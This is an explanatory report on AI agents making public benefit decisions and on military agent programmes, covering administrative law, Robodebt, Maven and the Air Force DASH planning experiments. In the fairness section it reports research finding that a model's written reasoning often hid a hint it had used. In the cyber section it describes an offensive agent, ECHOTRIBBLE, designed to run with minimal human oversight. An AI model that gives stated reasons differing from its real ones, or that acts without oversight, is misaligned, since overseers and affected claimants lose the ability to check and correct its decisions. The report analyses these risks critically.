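An agent can lawfully decide some cases if a statute allows software to decide them. These are mainly cases that depend on fixed rules and undisputed facts. When a refusal calls for judgement, the decision must usually be made by an official who has the legal power to refuse and can answer for it. Most of the relevant law is older than AI agents, and courts developed much of it to control human officials.

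### What a lawful refusal requires

Suppose the cleaner who claimed help with her rent later injures her back and applies for a disability benefit. An agent reads her form, her doctor's letter and a medical assessor's report, concludes that she can still do light work, and refuses the claim. The details vary by country, but a court reviewing the refusal would generally check whether it had a legal basis, whether the decision-maker had the power to decide, considered the relevant facts and gave reasons, and whether she could appeal.

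An agency may refuse a citizen's claim only on grounds that the law provides. An AI agent can find the right provision and check each condition, perhaps more thoroughly than a caseworker with forty files. But it also works from the agency's guidance, which can be wrong. If the legal test is whether she can work reliably, and the guidance covers only whether she can work at all, the refusal may be unlawful even though the AI agent followed its instructions exactly. Someone at the agency must be accountable for how the agency interprets the statute.

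Statutes usually give decision-making power to an office-holder, such as a minister or commissioner, whose staff exercise it in that person's name. British courts accept this partly because the minister answers to Parliament for what the staff do. An agent holds no office, and nobody can discipline it or call it before a parliamentary committee. A legislature can get around this by treating the software's output as an official's decision. Australia's social security law, for example, attributes a computer program's decisions to the head of the department.

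Without such a provision, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake. Two of the three judges held that it was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third objected that agencies could then disown what they had told people. On the majority's reasoning, a refusal issued by an agent alone might not be a decision either, so the cleaner might have nothing to appeal against.

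Even an express authorisation can stop covering an agent once the agent is updated. Wee, in *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, argues that a company's agent should keep only the authority that the business last expressly approved. In her example, an agent has to check a live register of suppliers before each order, until an update lets it use stored data instead. It keeps the same account and spending limit but no longer has to make the check on which its authority depended. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it authorised an agent that requested new medical evidence, and an update then let the agent rely on last year's.

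The decision-maker must also consider everything the law makes relevant and nothing else. An agent can read all 300 pages of a medical file, which a busy official might not do. The agency will find it harder to show that the agent ignored the cleaner's surname or postcode, because a model can respond to such details without mentioning them. The agency can test for this by changing only the surname and running the claim again.

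Writing reasons for a decision seems easy for an agent. It can tell the cleaner, in her own language, which condition she failed and which evidence counted against her. It is harder to establish whether those are the reasons that led to the decision.

An agent can also explain how to appeal and prepare the file, but an appeal to another copy of the same model would probably repeat any error. The cleaner needs an independent person who can overturn the refusal, including by ruling that the agency misread the law. That person needs a record of what the agent did. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that American agencies have guidance on which AI-related materials to preserve, but no single approach for all of them. An agency that keeps the refusal letter but not the agent's log may be unable to show which evidence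 the agent considered.

### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a disability benefit has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises such decisions, because someone who needs the money can hardly refuse consent.

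That law must include suitable safeguards. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 itself guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to state one's case and a right to contest the result. For decisions authorised by law, it leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the legislature. Health data face a further restriction, which makes a disability claim harder to automate than a parking permit. An agency can base a solely automated decision on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

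An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each refusal. The Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have to explain the score, and it would not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

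The case concerned private credit, but the same reasoning could apply when a caseworker signs what an agent recommends. That reasoning doesn't settle how much reliance is too much. If caseworkers accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations, they may be deferring to the agent, or the agent may usually be right.

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, also want the law to address who delegated authority to the system, not just whether a human was present. They would require a higher standard of human review for decisions about public benefits. Agencies may struggle to staff these reviews. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

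Germany has permitted fully automated administrative decisions since 2017. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, another legal provision must allow the automation, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A separate rule for social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, lets software decide a claim unless there is a reason for an official to handle it individually. The agency must still consider significant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

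Under the German rule, software could probably calculate the cleaner's benefit once an official had accepted that she was disabled. Whether her back allows light work is a medical judgement, which is a good reason for an official to handle the case. But if the agent sorts the claims, it also decides which ones an official sees, and a claim it wrongly classifies as routine may never reach one.

### The American position

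The United States has no general statute on whether an agency may delegate its decisions to software. Courts usually presume that an agency head can delegate to subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. Software is neither a subordinate nor an outsider. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whom Wee cites, regards agentic AI as an instrument. On that view, the official who uses it has made the decision, much as if she had used a calculator.

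The comparison is weaker if the official never looks at the case. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", meaning whoever decides must consider the evidence, though staff may sift and summarise it first. An official who signed a thousand agent-written refusals in a day would seem to break this rule, but a claimant might struggle to prove it, because a later ruling in the same dispute discouraged courts from questioning officials about how they reached their decisions.

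Statutes and the constitutional right to due process add requirements. The Social Security Act gives disability claimants a right to a hearing and requires an unfavourable decision to discuss the evidence and give reasons in understandable language. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decided how much process someone is due before losing disability benefits by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's costs. This test resembles the delegation rule, except that the agency must count the claimant's loss. The Court allowed the government to stop payments before a full hearing, partly because the claimant could have one afterwards.

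Two executive orders of 29 September 2026 leave the question open. Order 14434 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not address autonomous systems acting for agencies or change agencies' legal authority. For now it keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises as covering systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That definition does not give software the legal authority to refuse the cleaner's claim.

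Order 14432 establishes America.gov as a single entry point to federal services. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* reports that, at launch, the site's chatbot answered questions and directed people to services. Users are eventually meant to complete transactions there. But agencies keep their statutory responsibilities, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, and people can still apply by phone, by post or in person. The order requires the AI to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent". The cleaner might one day submit her claim through America.gov, but the order doesn't appear to change who decides it.

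Sue Ghosh Stricklett, writing for RealClearDefense, connects the two orders with federal work on autonomous systems. She asks who may authorise an agent, how far its authority extends, and what should happen when its solution needs permission that nobody has granted. She is right that these questions are unsettled, and renaming the technology does not answer them.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

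Two earlier scandals involved much simpler software than an AI agent, so they are better evidence of how public institutions behave when they automate than of how AI agents behave.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared what benefit claimants had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the figures didn't match and the claimant didn't supply better evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. People with irregular work could therefore be told to repay money they didn't owe.

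Suppose a student earned A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits. Her annual income was A$16,900, which averages A$650 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$250 for each fortnight she claimed. She would receive a demand for A$3,250 that she didn't owe.

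The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with social security law. Staff who handled the cases also objected. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several of the debts unlawful, but the department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question and the scheme continued.

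The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay large amounts of childcare benefit. Under its all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had received €12,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last €100 of her own contribution might have to repay the whole €12,000. From 2013 a risk model helped to select applications for checks, and lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory.

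Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted unlawfully in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so parents who appealed often lost. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

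In both cases, an agency applied a bad rule to a very large number of people, who then had to disprove the result with old payslips or childcare receipts. Their complaints looked like individual disputes, and managers who wanted the savings or the fraud recoveries had little reason to look for a common cause. Officials warned these managers, with little effect. Software contributed far more to Robodebt than to the Dutch affair, where people wrote, applied and upheld the harshest rule.

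### What an agent would have changed

A capable agent could have removed the practical reason for income averaging, which was that asking employers for payslips took staff time. The department saved that time by making claimants do the work. An agent could have requested the payslips, read them and found that the student had earned nothing while she was claiming. In the Dutch case, it could have asked the parent for the missing €100 receipt. In MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*, Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, said her agent found that a missing utility bill was delaying her tax refund and uploaded the bill. She had not yet confirmed that the refund would arrive.

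If the Dutch agency had told a well-behaved agent to reclaim the full amount whenever a parent couldn't prove every payment, the agent would have applied that harsh rule quickly and thoroughly, without softening it. An agent could also make an unlawful demand more convincing. Robodebt's letters were crude enough to make some people suspicious, but an agent could send each person a fluent explanation that cites the statute.

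Staff noticed the problems partly because they dealt with the cases. If agents handled the cases, fewer people would be in a position to object. An agency could tell its agents to report patterns, such as a sudden rise in successful appeals, and this might reveal a fault earlier than a caseworker could. But managers who ignored their own lawyers could also ignore an agent's report or switch the agent off.

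An agent's errors may also be harder to challenge all at once. Robodebt applied the same arithmetic to everyone, so one legal argument was enough to undermine the whole scheme. If an agent misread a regulation in the same way every time, a court could correct that too. But if its mistakes depended on how each doctor worded a letter, a ruling on the cleaner's case might do little for anyone else.

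### Would an agent be fairer than an official?

Supporters of automated decisions can point to officials' inconsistency and delays. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) compared American disability examiners who had received similar cases, and estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the outcome depended on which examiner handled the claim. Initial decisions on disability claims took more than seven months on average in 2024. An agency can also test an agent before it decides any real claim, by running the same file through it a hundred times or changing one fact to see whether the decision changes. It can't test a caseworker this way, because the caseworker would remember the file.

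This is a strong argument against assuming that a human decision is fair, but it doesn't establish that an agent's decisions are correct. Robodebt was extremely consistent and still made wrong decisions. An agency would have to test its agent against correct decisions, which may be hard to identify if examiners disagree about 23% of applicants.

Critics object that an explanation written after a decision is not a reason for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested this by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose more of what influences their answers, but an agency would need evidence of that before relying on their stated reasons. An agent might tell the cleaner that the assessor's report was decisive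 when its decision had depended on something else in her file.

Human officials also rationalise their decisions, and nobody can read their minds. Public law therefore holds agencies to the reasons they gave at the time. American courts, for example, generally won't uphold a decision on grounds the agency's lawyers think of later. An agency can test an AI agent's reasons more directly. If the agent's stated reason for refusing the claim is that the cleaner can walk 200 metres, the agency can change the figure to 20 and run the file again. If the agent still refuses the claim, the distance probably wasn't decisive. If it approves the claim, the distance mattered, but a person still has to judge whether the law allows it to matter that much.

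The other main objection concerns discretion, the freedom the law gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they often leave room for exceptions. English courts let agencies adopt general policies but require them to listen to anyone with something new to say. The cleaner, for example, may have a back that lets her work three days a week, but not know in advance which three.

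Robodebt's software could not have interpreted such a letter, but a language-model agent can, so the old complaint that computers only follow rigid rules is now much weaker. The remaining question is one of authority. Making an exception for the cleaner uses public money in a way that no rule specifically required, and refusing may leave her without an income. Either way, someone should be able to defend the decision to her, to other claimants and to the legislature. An agent can write that defence but faces no consequences if the defence is bad.

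One compromise would let agents approve claims but not refuse them. If an agent approved 60,000 of 100,000 claims, the same caseworkers could spend two and a half times as long on each of the other 40,000. Wrong approvals would still cost money, and an agency that later tried to recover the money could be pursuing people for its own mistakes. Caseworkers would also know that the agent had approved none of the files they received, and might refuse too readily, which would bring back the problem in SCHUFA. The agency could reduce this risk by sending them some claims that the agent would have approved, without marking which ones.

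## What are armed forces handing to agents?

Armed forces mostly use agents for searching, summarising and drafting. Some newer systems also direct sensors, suggest targets or draft war plans, but commanders say people still decide what to strike. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from the Pentagon and its suppliers.

### How a headquarters turns intelligence into orders

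A headquarters works in a cycle of sensing, interpreting, planning, deciding, acting and assessing. Suppose a drone films enemy trucks near a river. The intelligence section works out whether they are carrying fuel or bridge parts. If it is bridge parts, the enemy probably intends to cross, so planners draft options such as shelling the trucks, moving troops to the riverbank, or waiting to see where the crossing will be. The commander chooses one, the operations section turns it into orders, and units carry them out. The headquarters then uses another drone to check what happened to the trucks, and the cycle starts again.

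Large American military headquarters still divide their staff into sections as Napoleon's did, now with labels such as J2 for intelligence. When they have time, staff plan in seven steps: they take on the task, analyse it, develop courses of action, test them in war games, compare them, get the commander's approval for one, and write the plan. According to Scale AI, staff often skip computer simulations in a crisis because they need specialists and can take days.

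Agents can help with any of these steps. A planning agent produces a draft or a recommendation, whereas an autonomous weapon, as American policy defines it, can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. An army can have either without the other. Officers with dozens of planning agents might still send a human pilot to bomb the trucks, and a drone that picks its own targets might be carrying out a plan that officers wrote by hand. But if an agent's target list went straight to armed drones, no person would have chosen the targets.

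### Alerting agents and planning agents

Scale AI is building two systems for the Pentagon, one for sensing and interpreting and the other for planning.

In the first, which it calls agentic alerting, a small program monitors each sensor for anything unusual. If a ground sensor picks up vibrations, its program sends the location to a coordinating agent, which points a better camera at the spot or sends a drone. Other agents compare the new picture with radar, intercepted signals and earlier reports. They then rank the event against everything else that is happening and alert the right people. If the object is moving, the agents predict its route and turn cameras to points further along it.

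The second look can remove most false alarms. Suppose sensors record 10,000 events in a night, of which ten are real threats, and the first sensor flags all ten along with 1% of the harmless events. Staff would get about 110 alerts, of which only 9% would be real. If a second, independent sensor also confirmed all ten threats and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, staff would get about 11 alerts, of which ten would be real. But an enemy can plant decoys that fool both sensors. Fifty such decoys would raise the total to about 61 alerts, of which only one in six would be real.

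An alerting agent turns a camera without needing approval. Delegating this seems reasonable because someone can turn the camera back, but a camera pointed at a decoy may miss the real trucks.

In the planning design, an officer asks for options in ordinary language. Agents collect the relevant orders, intelligence and supply figures, and draft several courses of action. They run each one through the military's existing simulations, such as SAFE-SiM, which models combat from the seabed to space. Agents read the results, write a report, change some assumptions and run the simulations again. The planners compare the results and take the best options to the commander. Scale AI thinks this could cut the time to test a plan from weeks or months to hours or days, and let planners use simulations without a specialist.

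Scale AI also talks of running hundreds of thousands of simulated variations. This would help with uncertainty about things the simulation varies, such as the weather or the enemy's route, but it won't reveal a mistake that all the runs share. If the simulation assumes that a bridge can carry a 60-tonne tank and the real limit is 40 tonnes, a plan that sends the tank across will fail however many times the agents test it. The company hopes that plans will eventually update themselves from live sensor data, but acknowledges that they can't do this yet.

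### Smaller staffs

If agents do much of the collecting and drafting, a headquarters may need fewer people. Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), a report for CSIS, proposes three ways to organise a smaller staff.

The "Networked Staff" keeps today's sections but gives each one an agent. The intelligence agent works out where the enemy might go and passes this to the artillery agent, which picks targets and checks how much ammunition is left. People review the results. This design changes the least, but it could fail if the links between the agents break.

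In the "Relational Staff", competing teams of agents each produce a whole plan. A commander might tell one team to plan a defence and another to plan an early attack, then choose between the two plans. This design needs fewer people but depends heavily on the commander knowing what to ask for.

The "Adaptive Staff" organises people and agents around the planning cycle. For example, a small staff works with a planning agent to draft a plan for a defence along a ridge and a river. Other agents revise the plan as supplies run down or the enemy changes direction, and the staff responds to the revisions.

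Jensen and Strohmeyer favour smaller staffs mainly because they would be faster and more likely to survive an attack. Information would pass through fewer hands. Chinese military doctrine emphasises attacking an enemy's command networks, and a large headquarters is easier to find and hit than a small, dispersed staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer also hope commanders would have more time to think.

The survival argument seems strong even without agents. But Jensen and Strohmeyer expect the remaining officers to take over when networks fail, and twenty people who normally rely on agents can't do by hand what used to take several hundred. An army would need to keep some spare staff, or accept much simpler plans when the agents are unavailable. Jensen and Strohmeyer also recognise that the tedious work of making a plan teaches officers a lot that reading one may not.

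Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, though nobody had tried any of the three designs with real agents. The researchers had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assess written descriptions of the designs against three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing), and groups of about ten officers discussed the results in three workshops. Jensen and Strohmeyer rightly call the results "only illustrative", but they also claim in their summary that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster". Language models can't establish that by assessing written descriptions. The Pentagon's AI office funded the report, and the researchers used software from Scale AI, Strohmeyer's employer.

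Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants to go further and organise agents into units under human commanders, who would be responsible for all the risk. He has run such a force from his basement since 2023, but as a hobby. His agents look for underpriced computer hardware, so his experience is weak evidence about commanding agents in a war.

### The American programmes

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense. GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* lists the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects", which include Agent Network for commanders, and GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents for office work. Agents became official policy quickly. Seven months earlier, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short report for a Pentagon-sponsored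 information centre, had found no mention of "agentic warfare" on the military's public websites.

| Programme | What the AI does | What people do | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Labels possible targets, combines data and ranks ways to strike | Check the labels and order strikes | Widespread, including in the Iran war |
| Thunderforge | Drafts plans and runs war games | Review the drafts and decide | Prototype, under test at two commands in January 2026 |
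| Agent Network | Searches intelligence and presents options | Select targets and order strikes | Launched in June 2026, with no results at the launch |
| GenAI.mil | Answers questions, drafts text and runs agents that staff build | Ask, check and use the results | More than 1.7 million users in nine months |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Is meant to act against enemy computer networks | Set the conditions, with "minimal human oversight" | No working tool known |

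The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the project's software, which draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A user can then compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, choose one, order the strike and watch the result. Most of this is image recognition and ranking, which don't require an agent. Language models came later and let users question the data in plain English and build their own assistants.

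Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a more secure place in the budget.

The best-known evidence for Maven's effect comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this compares an exercise with a war, and military networks also improved a lot in those twenty years, so Maven may account for only part of the difference.

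Thunderforge is much less mature. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reported in March 2025 that Scale AI would build it with Microsoft and Anduril, a maker of military technology, for the American headquarters responsible for the Pacific and Europe. Staff officers there can spend hundreds of hours collecting data from incompatible computer systems before analysing it. Scale AI promised that the tools would be "always under human oversight". The company says language models can already handle planning paperwork, so Thunderforge concentrates on the harder job of developing and testing courses of action. Public tests of similar tools have only begun to show whether its plans are likely to be any good.

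Agent Network is the programme closest to what advocates mean by agentic warfare. Its agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

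This limit is important, but the agents still have a lot of influence. If they review 400 possible targets and show the commander five, the commander selects from those five and may never learn why the agents left out the other 395. The January strategy also described a wider role, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The promise about selecting and striking therefore describes the system at launch, and a later version could have more authority.

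Despite its name, Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, has little to do with agents that plan. Its purpose is to get large numbers of drones and other robotic systems to the forces faster, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

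### AI-supported targeting in real operations

The United States has confirmed that it used AI in its 2026 war with Iran. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI tools had cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. CSET cites media reports that Maven was an important part of the targeting. CSIS states more firmly that Maven helped the United States strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as it could have hit without the system.

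A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but with seven people working at any one time, one person could spend ten minutes on each. Staff also usually prepare many targets before a war starts. Judging how carefully people approved the strikes therefore takes more than the daily total. One would need to know how long they spent on each target, how often they rejected the software's suggestions, and how many strikes hit the wrong thing.

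CSIS suggests that Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous. It offers evidence for the speed but no error rates, and some of its account relies on Palantir's unpublished documents. An anonymous intelligence official, whom CSIS quotes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said that language models had made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. Without a published measurement, these figures are better treated as one insider's impression.

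The role of language models in these operations is less certain. News reports say that American forces used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and through another Palantir system in the capture of Venezuela's former president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026. CSIS repeats both reports but doesn't establish what Claude did. It might have summarised documents, or it might have helped to compare courses of action. (Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the terms on which the military may use Claude.)

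None of this shows an agent running a military operation. CSIS describes people using software to find targets and choose weapons, but gives no example of an agent that selected a target on its own authority or wrote a plan that a commander then carried out. Such cases might exist in secret, but for now this is speculation.

### Cyber operations

Armed forces may let agents act by themselves in cyberspace before they allow it elsewhere. An attack on a computer network can spread faster than a person can respond, and an agent can respond with software alone. Many defensive actions are also easy to reverse. If an agent wrongly disconnects an officer's laptop, someone can reconnect it.

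The US Army is paying for this kind of defence through Project Griffin, which will develop agents to respond to attacks on its networks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, an official claimed that the Army's existing monitoring software detects malicious activity about 90% of the time. He didn't say how often it flags harmless activity, which would matter much more once an agent could disconnect computers without asking. In October 2026 the Army had not yet decided which actions to allow, and its cyber commander said that all agent work still had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

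The Army's plans for attack are more ambitious. In a public notice in July 2026, it asked companies to propose a tool, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that could find and neutralise targets on computer networks. The project's web page says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The Intercept obtained documents that describe the agent's missions as mainly offensive, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. It is not known whether the project has produced a working tool.

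Attack is much less suitable for delegation to agents than defence. On its own network, the Army can limit what an agent reaches and repair what it breaks, but it may not know what the computers on someone else's network do. Experts told The Intercept that such agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water company's, on the way to a target. An operator who could communicate with the agent might stop it in time, but the project calls for as little communication as possible, so the agent could easily be acting without human involvement once it starts work.

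### Logistics and administration

Far more military staff use AI for office work than for targeting. GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives the Pentagon's roughly three million personnel access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists likely uses such as comparing supply reports, drafting transport requests and researching purchases. Officials have also boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

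The usage figures are impressive but a little hard to reconcile. ExecutiveGov reported more than 1.7 million users over the first nine months. On 24 September, Graham (2026) relayed a senior official's higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Both could be right if hundreds of thousands of people had just joined and nearly everyone used the site that week, or the two counts may define a user differently.

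Staff have also built more than half a million custom agents on GenAI.mil, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Google sponsored that page, and staff used its software to build the agents. This is about one agent for every three or four users. Some may carry out long tasks, but others could be little more than chatbots with saved instructions, or abandoned experiments. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

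Individual agents can save a lot of time. MeriTalk reported that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another cut the time to write a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't include error rates. If an officer needed five minutes to check each report, the agent would still save more than 13 minutes.

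Supply is harder because the agent has to know what units actually have. Suppose an artillery battery lists 200 shells in a spreadsheet on Monday and fires 150 on Tuesday. An agent that reads Monday's spreadsheet on Wednesday will count 200 shells and send the next truck to another unit. Air operations could also benefit from newer information. CSET thinks AI could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which American staff plan each day's flights, so that Thursday's missions could depend less on what planners knew on Monday.

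Combining such data also creates new sensitive information. Garrett Lee, who sells security products for the technology company Broadcom, gives the example of an AI system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records. None of the records alone may be very sensitive, but together they could show which units will be least ready to fight over the next two months. A spy who gained access to the agent could therefore identify those units as quickly as a logistics officer could.

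### China and Ukraine

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI changes fighting as much as engines and computer networks did. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" in his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress. The idea covers both drones and command systems, so a display of Chinese drones is not evidence that China uses agents to plan its wars.

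Some Chinese officers make much the same argument as Scale AI. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, found that some expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of 59 Chinese-language journal articles by Sam Bresnick of CSET, found other experts worried about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. Journal articles show what officers are debating, but may reveal little about what the army has in service.

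In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander that could direct large simulated battles by itself, rather than only give advice. They confined it to the laboratory. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army itself, so it has a strong reason not to hand command to software.

A Scale AI paper claims that work on a Chinese "command brain" for planning battles is "well underway". This may be true, but the paper is not a reliable source on China, because it also refers to a "Sino-Soviet war of 1979". China's war that year was with Vietnam.

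Ukraine offers better evidence of what AI does in a long war. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map, while software called Avengers looks for Russian vehicles in drone video. The defence ministry has said that Avengers finds about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, although it could count the same tank many times. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, from the US Army War College, illustrates how an officer might use these tools. In its example, the software filters out most of the activity and alerts him to a suspected armoured column three kilometres away. It suggests that the enemy may be preparing an artillery position there, and he requests a strike through Delta.

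In this scene, AI does much of the sensing and interpreting, and the officer decides. This kind of decision support, which Maven also provides, doesn't need an agent that makes plans.

Ukraine's drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), but people fly most of them by remote control. Some can now steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight, once a pilot has picked the target, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

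## How well do agents plan and judge in war?

In public tests, AI tools have drafted military options much faster than people, and in one test the best tool's options were also far more likely to work. None of these tests shows that a headquarters with agents would win more battles. Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises often escalate, though how often depends heavily on how researchers set up the crisis.

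### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published the most about how such tools perform. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), developers spend two weeks building software for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Six companies and one military team built tools for both DASH 2 and DASH 3, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of crews working without them. A later experiment, MASH, linked the tasks from the first three DASH experiments. All the figures below come from the Air Force or its officers.

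| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about a target | No figure | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accounts differ |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a fuller plan around the weapon | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Viable options: 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
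| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 job in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 jobs in the same time | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and draft plans | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the times from the DASH 2 experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that some of the AI's options were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, and in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. But the official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

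Both accounts could be right, because Claude didn't say how often people made mistakes. Suppose people and the AI both get 30% of their options wrong. If people write three options and the AI writes ten, about one of the people's options and three of the AI's would be bad, so an officer would have more bad options to find in the AI's list. Claude and the official account may also have had different tools in mind. For one tool, 70% of recommendations were valid, and the U.S. Department of War claimed that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

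Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem, three times as long as people took to write their own. More options also may not lead to a better choice. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* cites research by Eppler and Mengis in which more information improved decisions only up to a point.

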